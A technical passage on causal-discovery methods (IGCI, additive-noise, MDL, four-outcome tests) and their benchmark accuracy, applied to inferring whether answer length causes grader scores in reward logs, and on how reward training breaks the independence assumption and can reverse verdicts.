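The forward value of C is log 2 − 1 = −0.307, so the rule correctly gives B → S. The condition holds exactly because a uniform density can't be correlated with anything. In the backward direction, the last two rows differ by 0.5, and the density and the slope are the same function. Half of all answers have a length below 0.5 and therefore a score below 0.25, so scores cluster at the low end, where the supposed function from score to length is steepest. These results depend on the distribution of lengths, which training can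 change.

With real data, an analyst can estimate C without knowing f. The analyst sorts the rows by length, divides the gap in score between each pair of neighbouring rows by the gap in length, and averages the logs of these ratios. For example, five answers with lengths 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have scores of 0, 0.0625, 0.25, 0.5625 and 1. The ratios are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and their logs average −0.22. This estimate already has the correct sign, and it approaches −0.307 as the number of rows grows.

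### Why believe the condition?

Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of this condition "the most delicate part" of their theory. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (Janzing, Steudel and colleagues, 2014) offers two more arguments for the rule. One uses the fact that a function from 0 to 1 can be much steeper than average only for a small share of its inputs. If someone draws several inputs evenly at random, the chance that their log slopes add up to c or more is at most e^(−c). In the squared example, the backward log slopes of 20 scores add up to about 6.1 on average. Twenty scores drawn evenly at random would reach that total at most 0.2% of the time, so it is hard to believe that the scores in the example were drawn without regard to the function.

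For their other argument, they use a fine grid and count the increasing functions in each direction that pass through every observed point. IGCI then amounts to comparing how probable the data are in each direction if a function is picked at random first and the inputs are then picked evenly at random. Both arguments rely on an even spread being the natural default for a cause, and someone who has no reason to expect that of answer lengths can reasonably reject them.

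*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) derives IGCI from a related rule that first treats all possible values of the cause as equally likely, then treats all effects that each value allows as equally likely. Janzing explicitly says that this excludes an agent who picks functions and inputs to suit each other.

A developer could break the condition by converting every raw score into a percentile. Suppose the raw score rises with length. The percentile is then uniform whatever the distribution of lengths, and the slope of the function from length to percentile equals the density of the lengths. C is therefore positive unless the lengths are uniform, and IGCI would give the wrong direction, with the percentile as the cause of the length, even though she computed the percentile from the length.

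### The choice of reference distribution

These calculations use the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 as the reference against which IGCI measures irregularity. This reference suits variables with natural limits. A Gaussian is more natural for a variable without limits, such as the raw output of a reward model. The choice determines how the analyst rescales the columns before comparing their entropies. She rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 for a uniform reference, or to have a variance of 1 for a Gaussian reference.

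Daniušis and colleagues show that switching from a uniform to a Gaussian reference adds log σ_B − log σ_S to C, where σ_B and σ_S are the standard deviations of the two columns on the 0-to-1 scale. In the squared example, this changes C from −0.307 to −0.339, which leaves the conclusion the same. But if the grader has diminishing returns, with S = √B and uniform lengths, C is −0.193 with the uniform reference and +0.010 with the Gaussian one. An analyst could therefore infer B → S or S → B from the same noise-free log, depending on how they rescaled it.

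The uniform reference is also sensitive to outliers. If one answer in that log is ten times as long as the next longest, perhaps because the model got stuck in a loop, all the other lengths fall within a tenth of the range. C then jumps to about +0.96, and the conclusion reverses. Daniušis and colleagues found such disagreements between the references surprisingly rare in their experiments. Mooij and colleagues call the choice of reference a difficult question and say that the inference problem is not well defined until a reference is chosen.

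### Does a reward log qualify?

IGCI seems at first to suit reward logs well. A length penalty is a formula, and a trained reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time. Such scores contain no measurement noise or randomness, unlike almost all data from biology and economics.

However, the score is a deterministic function of the whole answer and usually of the prompt as well. The log's B column records only one property of the answer, so everything else that affects the score acts as noise, as in an additive noise model. When the correlation is as modest as the 0.31 in *PIKA*, this noise is large.

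The theory does not fully cover noisy data. Daniušis and colleagues give a partial analysis for small amounts of noise, with a bound on the noise below which the effect still has lower entropy than the cause. Janzing and colleagues cover only the noise-free case because they consider the extensions to noisy data preliminary. Mooij and colleagues limit the method's practical use to strongly curved relationships with little noise, although it has had some success on noisier data.

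Noise in the score can reverse the inferred direction. In the squared example, adding enough Gaussian noise to the score to lower its correlation with length to 0.31 makes the score column almost Gaussian. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so with the Gaussian reference, C rises from −0.339 to about +0.18, and the method wrongly identifies the score as the cause. An analyst who compares entropies could not detect this error from the result, because that version of IGCI uses each column separately, and shuffling the scores among the answers would leave C unchanged.

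The version based on gaps does use the pairing of the rows, but noise affects it too. Two answers that differ by one token can have very different scores, so the ratios become large in both directions. The analyst has to calculate both directions separately and choose the smaller value. Repeated values also cause difficulty because a gap of zero has no logarithm. Token counts often repeat in a large log, and marks out of 10 repeat even more often. Early implementations dropped the repeats. Mooij and colleagues suggest keeping one row for each distinct length and weighting it by the number of repeats, but this does not deal with repeated scores.

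The gap version has one advantage for graders whose scores peak at a particular length, such as the earlier one that peaks at about 800 tokens. When a very short answer and a very long one get nearly equal scores, the backward ratio is enormous. Mooij and colleagues show that this leads to the correct direction if there is no noise and there are enough rows, even though the function is not invertible. With too few rows it can still fail, for instance if almost all the answers are on one side of the peak.

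A log could meet IGCI's conditions only if its score depended on length and nothing else. In that case the developer probably wrote the formula herself and doesn't need a statistical test to find the causal direction.

### Comparing prediction errors

A related method compares how well each column predicts the other. In *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression*, Blöbaum, Washio and Shimizu (2016) argue that the error is generally smaller when predicting the effect from the cause. They assume additive noise, an increasing function, and a slope uncorrelated with the density of the cause. The last assumption is close to IGCI's condition, which uses the logarithm of the slope instead.

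Suppose length and score both run from 0 to 1, and lengths are uniformly distributed. The score rises with a slope of 0.5 over the shorter half of the lengths and 1.5 over the longer half, plus a little noise. In the shorter half, an error in the score becomes an error twice as large in the length; in the longer half, it becomes one two-thirds as large. The squares of these factors, 4 and 0.44, average 2.2, so the mean squared error is more than twice as large when predicting length from score as when predicting score from length. This result again depends on how the lengths are distributed. If only 5% of the answers were in the shorter half, the average would be 0.6 and the comparison would give the wrong direction.

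Blöbaum and colleagues' theorem compares the true function with its exact inverse. When there is noise, a curve fitted to predict lengths from scores differs from that inverse. In their example, the effect is the cause plus noise, with the cause uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise between −0.5 and 0.5. For an effect of 1, the exact inverse gives a cause of 1, but the least-squares prediction is 0.75. This difference shrinks as the noise decreases, so the theorem is a better guide for a nearly noise-free log than for a typical reward log.

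### Comparing description lengths

Other methods use the idea of the shortest description but allow only certain kinds of description. They follow the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest total encoding of model and data. For B → S, the analyst adds up the bits needed to describe the lengths, the curve from length to score, and the scores' deviations from that curve. She does the same for S → B and chooses the direction with the smaller total.

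These totals include the data, while the original principle concerns only distributions, so it isn't obvious that they measure the same thing. Marx and Vreeken proved that, with ideal encodings, the data add the same expected number of bits in both directions, so including them doesn't change the comparison on average. Practical encodings are not ideal, because the analyst must choose a family of curves and distributions in advance.

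In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) argue that existing methods neglect the description of the cause. One method assigns both columns the same description length, and others assume a fixed distribution shape, such as a uniform or a Gaussian. On Mooij and colleagues' collection of real cause-effect pairs, they tested how well the description length of the cause predicts the direction by itself. For four existing methods, it scored between 49% and 56% on a measure where 50% is chance, while the full methods scored between 68% and 81%. In effect, these methods mostly compare how well a curve fits in each direction, much as a comparison of prediction errors does.

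Their own method calculates the number of bits needed to store the cause to within a given error, using rate-distortion theory, which studies this kind of problem. They set the permitted error using a standard rule for the width of histogram bars, measure how quickly the entropy of the column grows as the bars get narrower, and calculate the number of bits from the permitted error and this growth rate. For the mechanism, they fit simple curves such as polynomials and logarithms and treat the deviations as Gaussian.

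The main version scored 82% on the same measure, the highest of the methods tested, and got the direction right for 72% of the pairs. On one simulated collection it was right only 6% of the time, while two older methods were right every time. A result that far below chance means the method's assumptions consistently led it to the wrong direction.

Whole-number scores in a reward log could cause problems for this method. A column with only ten distinct values has a short description however narrow the bars become, which favours naming the score as the cause. In principle, rounding has the opposite effect on IGCI and favours naming the score as the effect. IGCI treats the variable with the lower entropy as the effect, and the differential entropy of a column with finitely many values is minus infinity.

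## How often the methods are right, and when they should abstain

Researchers usually test these methods on real data with CauseEffectPairs, a collection also known as the Tübingen pairs. The best methods identify the right direction for about seven pairs in ten. Most of them give a direction for every pair, even when their assumptions clearly fail. Some statisticians object that an analyst should report a direction only when a model in that direction passes a statistical test and the reverse model fails it.

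### The benchmark

Mooij and colleagues built the collection from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. It contains 100 pairs of variables, such as a car's horsepower and its fuel consumption, whose causal direction seems clear from background knowledge. They ran their tests on 95 of the pairs. When a dataset supplied several similar pairs, they gave each one less weight, because a method that is right about one will probably be right about the others.

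The additive-noise method, which picks the direction with less dependence between the residuals and the supposed cause, was right 63 ± 10% of the time. Its AUC, which also takes its confidence into account, was 0.74 ± 0.05. If one pair of variables is listed with the cause first and another with the effect first, AUC is the chance that the method more strongly favours "the first causes the second" for the pair where that is true, so guessing gives 0.5.

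These figures rest on little independent evidence. If the 37 datasets are treated as independent tests, tossing a coin for each would give at least 23 right answers (62%) roughly 9% of the time. Mooij and colleagues acknowledge that statistically significant conclusions would need more data. Results from a small collection can be very misleading. For example, information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), which compares how evenly the two variables are spread, had reached about 80% accuracy in earlier tests, but its accuracy dropped sharply on the larger benchmark.

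The answer key has weaknesses too. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* points out that nobody established the directions by intervention, and that hidden common causes or selection may affect some pairs. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* classes about 15% of the collection as time series, which breaks the usual assumption that the rows are independent.

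### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Brogueira and Figueiredo ran 17 earlier methods and four versions of their own on the benchmark. The table shows some of their results and results from two other papers.

| Method | Basis for the decision | Accuracy | Average accuracy, most confident answers first | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Description length | 73% | 86% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
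| RDMDL, main version | Description length | 72% | 87% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| RECI | Prediction error | 71% | 76% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| SynthNN | Neural network | 67% | – | *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery* |
| CDSP | Strength of evidence against each linear model | 62% | – | *CDSP* |
| LOCI | Noise whose spread varies with the cause | 62% | 50% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
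| IGCI | Distribution of the cause | 61% | 73% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| Additive noise | Independence of residuals | 60% | 63% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| LiNGAM | Independence of residuals, straight lines only | 44% | – | *CDSP* |

The CDSP and LiNGAM figures are plain counts over all 100 pairs, so they are not strictly comparable with the weighted ones.

SLOPE, a method by Marx and Vreeken, has the highest accuracy. By the same rough calculation, random guessing would do as well on 37 independent datasets only 0.4% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But SLOPE is the best of 21 entries, and researchers have compared methods on these pairs for years. It also does badly elsewhere, getting 7% of pairs right on one simulated collection.

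The fourth column of numbers and labels shows whether a method would do better by abstaining when it is unsure. To calculate it, the researchers rank the method's answers by confidence and average its accuracy as they add answers, starting with the most confident. SLOPE is right much more often when it is confident, so an analyst who ignored its doubtful answers would make fewer mistakes. Ignoring LOCI's doubtful answers would make the results less accurate.

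SynthNN is a neural network that receives a scatterplot of the two variables as an image and outputs a causal direction. Its accuracy on the benchmark averaged 67% but varied widely with the network's random starting weights. It trained only on simulated pairs, but the benchmark's real pairs influenced the training data. The researchers weighted the different kinds of simulated pairs so that nine existing methods would score about as well on them as on the benchmark, and they chose a setting in this procedure to improve SynthNN's results. The 67% therefore does not come from a clean test on unseen data. A similar network that other researchers had trained directly on the benchmark reached 73%.

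Small choices in the software can matter as much as the choice of method. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* reports an accuracy of only 40% for the additive-noise method, compared with 60% in Brogueira and Figueiredo's table. The same two researchers wrote both papers and used code from the same package, but for the earlier paper they replaced the independence test with a faster one and made other minor changes.

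The benchmark's causes are also more often discrete than its effects, so a method can score well by picking whichever variable has fewer distinct values as the cause. To check, Brogueira and Figueiredo kept only the pairs in which each variable had at least a third as many distinct values as there were rows. Their method did slightly better on these, with an AUC of 0.85, so it does not depend on this imbalance. But only 39% of the benchmark's weight remained, equivalent to about 14 datasets. A large reward log would easily fail this filter. In a log of 100,000 answers of up to 5,000 tokens, the length column could have at most 5,000 distinct values, or 5% of the number of rows, and marks out of 10 would have far fewer.

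### Rounded, capped and pass/fail scores

Mooij and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ to the data. With the uniform reference, the version of IGCI that uses the gaps between neighbouring rows then did no better than chance, even though no plausible causal relationship depends on a change that small.

Repeated values can explain this sensitivity. Suppose many answers share a mark of 7 out of 10. The gap between two such marks is zero, so the software skips it. Adding the noise makes the gap about a billionth, and a slope calculated from it is enormous or tiny. The logarithm of that slope usually has an absolute value well above 10, while most other log slopes are much closer to zero. The average then mostly reflects which column has more repeats.

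When a log has rounded scores and finely recorded lengths, IGCI identifies the score as the effect. This is correct only by accident, because the same calculation would identify length as the effect if the log recorded lengths in bands of 100 tokens and scores to six decimal places.

Additive-noise methods that use entropy scores instead of measuring dependence directly have a similar problem. They add the entropy of the supposed cause to the entropy of the residuals and choose the direction with the smaller total. In theory, this is equivalent to choosing the direction with less dependence, and entropies take less computation to estimate. But Mooij and colleagues found that estimates of differential entropy can be very sensitive to rounding, and some of the scores failed on data with repeated values.

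Heavy rounding can lead two entropy-based methods to opposite conclusions. Whole-number scores have very low estimated entropy, so IGCI classifies the score as the effect. The additive-noise version classifies it as the cause, because the same low entropy makes the total small when the score is the supposed cause.

A cap on scores also creates repeated values. If 40% of answers get full marks, 40% of the rows share one value, even if the grader scores the rest to many decimal places.

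Pass/fail scores are worse still, because an additive model almost never fits in the true direction. Suppose a grader passes 30% of 200-token answers and 90% of 800-token answers, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0. The residuals are 0.7 or −0.3 for the shorter answers and 0.1 or −0.9 for the longer ones, so they depend on length. They would be independent of length only if the pass rate were the same at every length, or if length alone determined whether an answer passed. The reverse model, from score to length, fits whenever the lengths of passed and failed answers have the same distribution apart from a shift. An additive-noise method would then wrongly identify the score as the cause, and more rows would not correct the error.

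### Four possible outcomes

A method that must name a direction makes a forced decision. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, a September 2026 paper by the statisticians Shreya Prakash, Fan Xia and Elena Erosheva, proposes an alternative. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as straight lines with independent noise, and tests it separately in each direction. Each test checks whether the model fits and whether the noise is independent of the supposed cause. Hoyer and colleagues had also tested the two directions separately, but Prakash and her co-authors argue that earlier work never spelled out how to interpret each combination of results. Theirs is as follows:

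| Model from B to S | Model from S to B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Rejected | The data favour B → S |
| Rejected | Survives | The data favour S → B |
| Rejected | Rejected | No direction; the class of models is probably wrong |
| Survives | Survives | No direction; there may be too few rows, or the direction may not be identifiable |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the first two conclusions, but its table and simulations agree with the version above.)

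This limits how often the procedure names the wrong direction. Suppose B causes S and the model from B to S is correct. A test at the 5% level will reject that model about 5% of the time. The procedure can name the wrong direction only when this happens, so it makes that error at most about 5% of the time, whereas a method forced to choose a direction has no such limit.

The analyst also repeats both tests on many resampled versions of the data, a technique called the bootstrap, and counts how often each of the four outcomes occurs.

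The three statisticians compared their test with DirectLiNGAM, a widely used version of LiNGAM. For two variables, it works like the additive-noise algorithm but fits only straight lines. They simulated 100 datasets of 3,000 points for each of several settings:

| Simulated relationship | DirectLiNGAM: right / wrong | Four-outcome test: right / wrong / no direction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, non-Gaussian cause and noise | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
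| Moderate curve (exponent 1.5) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Strong curve (exponent 3) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Straight line, Gaussian cause, clearly non-Gaussian noise | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Straight line, Gaussian cause, slightly non-Gaussian noise | 96 / 4 | 70 / 0 / 30 |
| Straight line, Gaussian cause and noise | 45 / 55 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

With either curve, DirectLiNGAM also had 100% bootstrap support for the wrong direction. The bootstrap measures whether a method would give the same answer on similar data, and an error that comes from fitting a line to a curve recurs in every resample. The bootstrap is more useful when the data contain no information about direction. In the fully Gaussian case, bootstrap support was split 43% to 57%, so an analyst would at least see that the direction was uncertain.

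Even a slight curve can make DirectLiNGAM give the wrong answer. In similar simulations, *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)*, by the same three statisticians, found that DirectLiNGAM was right every time with an exponent of 1.2 and wrong every time with an exponent of 1.25. On the real benchmark, LiNGAM's answers had bootstrap support of at least 90% for 57 of the 100 pairs, but they were wrong for 28 of those 57.

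The team also simulated a relationship resembling a plausible grader. The effect depended on the logarithm of the cause plus noise, with an S-shaped function keeping the result within a fixed range. The four-outcome test found the true direction in all 100 datasets when the analyst used the right functions, but never returned a direction when the analyst replaced either function with a straight line. This result is only empirical, because the underlying test was designed for additive noise and has no general guarantee for this kind of model.

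The three statisticians report results on real data for only three pairs, which they chose because the scatterplots looked roughly straight. Two pairs come from experiments with a ball on a track, in which its initial speed affects its later speed. For the first, with 94 measurements, the test named the right direction, though only 62% of the resamples agreed. For the second, with 202 measurements, neither direction's model failed, so the test abstained. It also abstained on temperature and ozone, where both models failed, possibly because of a hidden common cause. DirectLiNGAM was wrong about all three pairs. The test did better, with one right answer and two abstentions, but three hand-picked pairs can't establish an error rate.

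### What any procedure could decide

According to *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, work by the philosophers Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson indicates that there may be no uniformly consistent procedure for finding causal directions under common assumptions. With such a procedure, an analyst could choose an acceptable error rate and calculate a sample size that achieves it for every distribution the assumptions allow.

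In the linear model, non-Gaussian noise makes the causal direction identifiable. But for any fixed number of rows, some non-Gaussian noise is so close to Gaussian that a method forced to choose a direction would do little better than a coin toss.

Weaker guarantees are still possible. A direction is statistically decidable, roughly, if some procedure can keep the chance of a wrong answer below any chosen limit at every sample size and eventually reach the right answer as the data grow. The procedure must be allowed to give no answer until it has enough data. A weaker standard, progressive solvability, also allows it to retract an earlier answer as more data arrive. The consistency theorem for the additive-noise algorithm guarantees only that errors eventually become rare. Decidability would also limit the chance of a wrong answer for an analyst who has to stop at a particular number of rows,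 though still only if the model's assumptions hold.

### How often would the test abstain?

A developer may object that a test that usually gives no answer isn't much use. The simulations show part of this drawback. With slightly non-Gaussian noise, the four-outcome test avoided DirectLiNGAM's four errors but gave up 26 correct answers.

Large logs make abstention more likely if the model is even slightly wrong. No simple model describes a real grader exactly, and a test detects smaller misfits as the number of rows grows. In the simulations, 3,000 points were enough to reject both linear models in every dataset with a moderate curve. With 300,000 rows, a much slighter curve would have the same effect. A test can reject both models even when the direction is obvious. At the 5% level, this would happen for Hoyer and colleagues' weather stations, although a forced comparison gets the direction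 right.

Prakash, Xia and Erosheva designed CDSP for cases like this. It measures how far each direction's test statistic exceeds the rejection threshold, relative to how much that statistic varies between samples, and selects the direction with the weaker evidence against it. The idea is that when the class of models is slightly wrong, the true direction only fits poorly, while the false direction also has dependent noise. The comparison gives the right answer if these two faults together produce the stronger rejection.

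In simulations with 3,000 points, CDSP was right every time up to an exponent of 1.3, 88% of the time at 1.4 and 57% at 1.5. Tripling the number of points raised the 57% only to 65%. At an exponent of 3, it was wrong every time. On the benchmark, CDSP was wrong for 6 of the 27 pairs about which it was most confident, while LiNGAM was wrong for 28 out of 57. Among the 34 pairs that looked roughly linear, CDSP's 12 most confident answers were all right. CDSP therefore seems useful when a model is nearly right, but the analyst has to establish separately that it is.

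Abstention also cannot prevent every wrong answer. It helps when the models for both directions fail. For the earlier judge whose marks varied most for medium-length answers, a suitable four-outcome test with enough rows would reject both directions if all five lengths were equally common. But with the other set of probabilities in that example, the test would reject the true direction and accept the false one with high confidence. The same can happen with pass/fail scores.

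A developer could measure how often these errors and abstentions occur in reward logs without new training runs. She could run the test on single-checkpoint logs from many graders, using properties such as length, number of headings and number of citations. The score comes last in an ordinary episode, so a result of S → B would always be an error. Hidden common causes would make the other results harder to judge, because B → S is correct only if the grader responds to the property itself. She could check this by changing the property in some of the answers and grading them again.

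## Why training can break the independence assumption

Reward training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so the length of a trained model's answers depends partly on how the grader scores length. Tests that infer causal direction from the distribution of the cause assume there is no such dependence. With enough training, such a test can indicate that the score causes the length, even though the model finishes each answer before the grader scores it.

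Schölkopf and colleagues split the assumption into two parts. The first is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and the second is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. In the running example, the policy determines the distribution of lengths, and the grader's rule is the mechanism that turns a length into a score. A developer who replaces the grader and trains again may well get different lengths, which would violate the first part. If an analyst could then work out some of the grader's preferences from the lengths alone, the second part would fail too.

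### Links between mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues treat this as a general feature of agents, which they define as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

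In the full version of their mouse example, the mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

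The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which take new values in each trial. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variable is the mouse's decision rule for the choice, the probability of 0.75 for the position, and the probability of 0.9 for the cheese.

An ordinary causal graph of this example has arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese. A mechanised causal graph also includes the mechanism variables and any arrows between them. To find those arrows, an experimenter changes one mechanism in every trial, holds the others fixed, and lets the mouse learn until its behaviour settles. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse does better by going left, and its decision rule changes. The rule also changes if the ice starts sending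 the mouse the wrong way more often than not. The graph therefore has arrows from both probabilities to the decision rule.

These two arrows have different explanations. The mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Its response to the cheese's location, however, doesn't depend on any later consequence. Kenton and colleagues call the second kind of arrow terminal, and use it to identify what an agent pursues for its own sake.

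Such arrows break the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent, so Kenton and colleagues replace it with the weaker assumption that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. Under this assumption the mouse, unlike the ice, may adapt to bring about an outcome, such as getting the cheese. In a reward log, the weaker assumption allows an arrow from the grader's rule to the policy.

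Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on independent mechanisms apply only when the process that generates the data contains no agents. They give two examples of data that is probably unsuitable, one of which is data from reinforcement learning agents during training. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call the assumption of independent mechanisms equivalent to assuming that no agents are present. That seems too strong, because mechanisms can also be linked in other ways. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a recommender system earns its reward from a model that predicts users' clicks. If the developers fit that model to past data, a change in how users react also changes the reward rule, even though the reward rule is not an agent's decision. A reward model that developers refit to new human ratings would be a similar case.

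### Does it matter what counts as a mechanism?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that what makes a variable a mechanism is "left undefined". They point out that an analyst can draw essentially the same mouse example with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and one of his co-authors, Tom Everitt, also worked on Kenton and colleagues' earlier paper.

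Kenton and colleagues distinguish moving the cheese in every trial, which changes a mechanism, from moving it in a single trial, which changes only an object-level variable. This distinction helps an experimenter who has already chosen the variables, but it doesn't determine which ones belong in the graph.

The objection is serious for a definition of agency. It matters less for direction tests, because they can fail whenever the distribution of lengths depends on the grader's rule, no matter what the analyst calls that rule. A formula for the result of reward training shows how the distribution depends on it.

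### What training does to the distribution of lengths

Developers often train a model to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

average S − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, we divide each answer's probability under the new policy π by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that π produces. The result is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

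The best policy under this objective is the one given earlier, with each answer's original probability multiplied by exp(S/β):

π* = π_ref · exp(S/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Substituting the formula for π* into the definition of KL shows that, for any policy π,

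average S − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second term is never positive and is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The proof requires the average of exp(S/β) under the reference policy to be finite, which is always true if scores have an upper limit. The proof also works for continuous variables. Dymetman notes that researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning knew this exponential form long before people who train language models largely rediscovered it.

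Now suppose the score depends only on length, and the reference policy has the same distribution of lengths for every prompt. All answers of length b then gain the same factor, and the density of lengths becomes

p(b) ∝ p_ref(b) · exp(S(b)/β)

The distribution of the cause now contains the function that produces the effect, which clearly violates the information part of the assumption. An analyst who knows p_ref can recover that function from the lengths alone, up to its scale and an added constant.

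### A reversed verdict

The calculation below illustrates the effect on information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) and is not a published result. It uses the earlier noise-free examples, in which lengths are uniform between 0 and 1 before training and the score is either B² or √B. With the uniform reference, IGCI computes C, the average logarithm of the curve's slope over the logged answers. It infers B → S if C is negative and S → B if C is positive.

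| Penalty β | Average length if S = B² | C if S = B² | Direction inferred | C if S = √B | Direction inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | −0.307 | B → S | −0.193 | B → S |
| 1 | 0.59 | −0.083 | B → S | −0.293 | B → S |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | +0.126 | S → B | −0.371 | B → S |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | +0.421 | S → B | −0.475 | B → S |

In every row, length produces the score by the same formula as before, and only the mix of lengths has changed. For S = B², the verdict reverses at a β of about 0.72, when the average length has risen from 0.50 to 0.62. That change is not extreme, since answers almost tripled in length in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, although the scores in that experiment were not a fixed function of length.

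The verdict reverses because training concentrates answers among the longest, highest-scoring ones, where the curve B² is steepest. Under IGCI's rule, this concentration counts as evidence that the score came first. At β = 0.5, the false direction fits the independence condition better than the true one. The two averages that should be equal differ by 0.433 in the true direction and 0.067 in the false one. Before training, they differed by 0 in the true direction and 0.5 in the false one.

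When S = √B, the curve is steepest for short answers, and training makes short answers rarer. C therefore becomes more negative, so IGCI gives the correct direction by a larger margin. The independence assumption is just as false here, but the violation happens to favour the correct direction.

The same reasoning applies to other rising curves. As 1/β increases, C changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the score and the log slope among the model's answers. If the curve steepens throughout, this covariance is positive and C keeps rising. In the limit, all answers are as long as possible and C equals the log of the slope at the maximum length. A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and steepens throughout must end with a slope above 1, so C eventually becomes positive. If the curve flattens throughout, it ends with a slope below 1 and the test's verdict never reverses. The test is therefore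 safer with a grader that gives diminishing returns to length than with one that increasingly favours long answers.

Switching to a Gaussian reference only delays the reversal. With this reference and S = B², C is −0.021 at β = 0.5 and +0.165 at β = 0.25. Comparing prediction errors has the same weakness. In the earlier example with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, it starts to give the wrong direction when β falls below about 0.33, at which point only 16% of answers are in the shorter half.

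Training can also reverse the verdict for a monitoring score that no update used. Suppose the training score is S = B and the monitoring score is M = B². After training on S with β = 0.5, C for length and the monitoring score is +0.117, so IGCI would give M → B. A reversed verdict therefore can't show which score the developer trained on.

The original principle, which uses the shortest possible descriptions, would at least reveal the problem. A separate description of the trained lengths generally has to include the grader's curve, which is already in the description of the mechanism. Because of this overlap, Janzing and Schölkopf would reject the true direction, but they would also reject the false one if its descriptions overlapped. IGCI, by contrast, reduces the comparison to one number and gives a direction whenever that number isn't zero.

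### Causes that look intentional

Janzing describes a similar pattern in a mechanical toy, where a ball rolls in through one of three entries and out through one of three exits. Entry 1 leads to exit 2 or exit 3, while entries 2 and 3 both lead to exit 1, giving four possible paths. Anyone who considers all four paths equally likely must believe that the ball uses entry 1 half the time, only because that entry leads to two exits. Janzing remarks that giving more probability to causes with more possible effects suggests "intentional behaviour". He treats this as a paradox and avoids it by first assigning equal probability to the three entries.

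His rule is to infer the direction that makes the observed paths more probable. If the ball enters from the top, each path through entry 1 has probability 1/6 and each of the other two has probability 1/3. If it enters from the bottom, these probabilities are swapped. Now suppose a player drops the ball in from the top and likes entry 1. If she uses it more than half the time over many drops, the rule will wrongly indicate that the ball came from the bottom.

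Janzing's paper, which is not about trained models, separates what someone believes about the ball from how the device works. In a trained policy, however, the intentional-looking pattern is real. The factor exp(S/β) makes some lengths more common because of the scores they lead to.

### Lightly trained and frozen models

The size of the violation depends on how much training has changed the policy. With S = B² and β = 10, C is −0.285, compared with −0.307 before training. An analyst would hardly notice the difference, and the test would still give the right direction.

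Freezing the model is a less reliable protection than it sounds. Kenton and colleagues compare a trained policy to a thermostat. An installed thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They make the same distinction between a training process and the frozen policy it produces.

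Freezing the weights therefore restores the influence part of the assumption, because replacing the grader afterwards does not change the lengths. It does not restore the information part, because the lengths in the lower rows of the table would still reflect the grader's curve even if every row described a frozen model. The violation should be small if the model has never trained on this grader or a similar one. The reference policy may meet that condition, unless its developers already trained it on human ratings that favour the same lengths.

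Some frozen models can also adapt. Richens and Everitt consider agents that adjust to a change without retraining if they know what has changed. They compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment, and who must make good decisions without first experimenting on them. Similarly, a language model might write shorter answers if its prompt includes a rubric that penalises length. If the rubric varies from row to row, it is a common cause of length and score.

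Real training also departs from the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that nobody computes the exact optimum for a large language model. Training samples answers and updates the weights step by step, so a run that stops early may be much closer to the reference policy than the formula predicts for its β.

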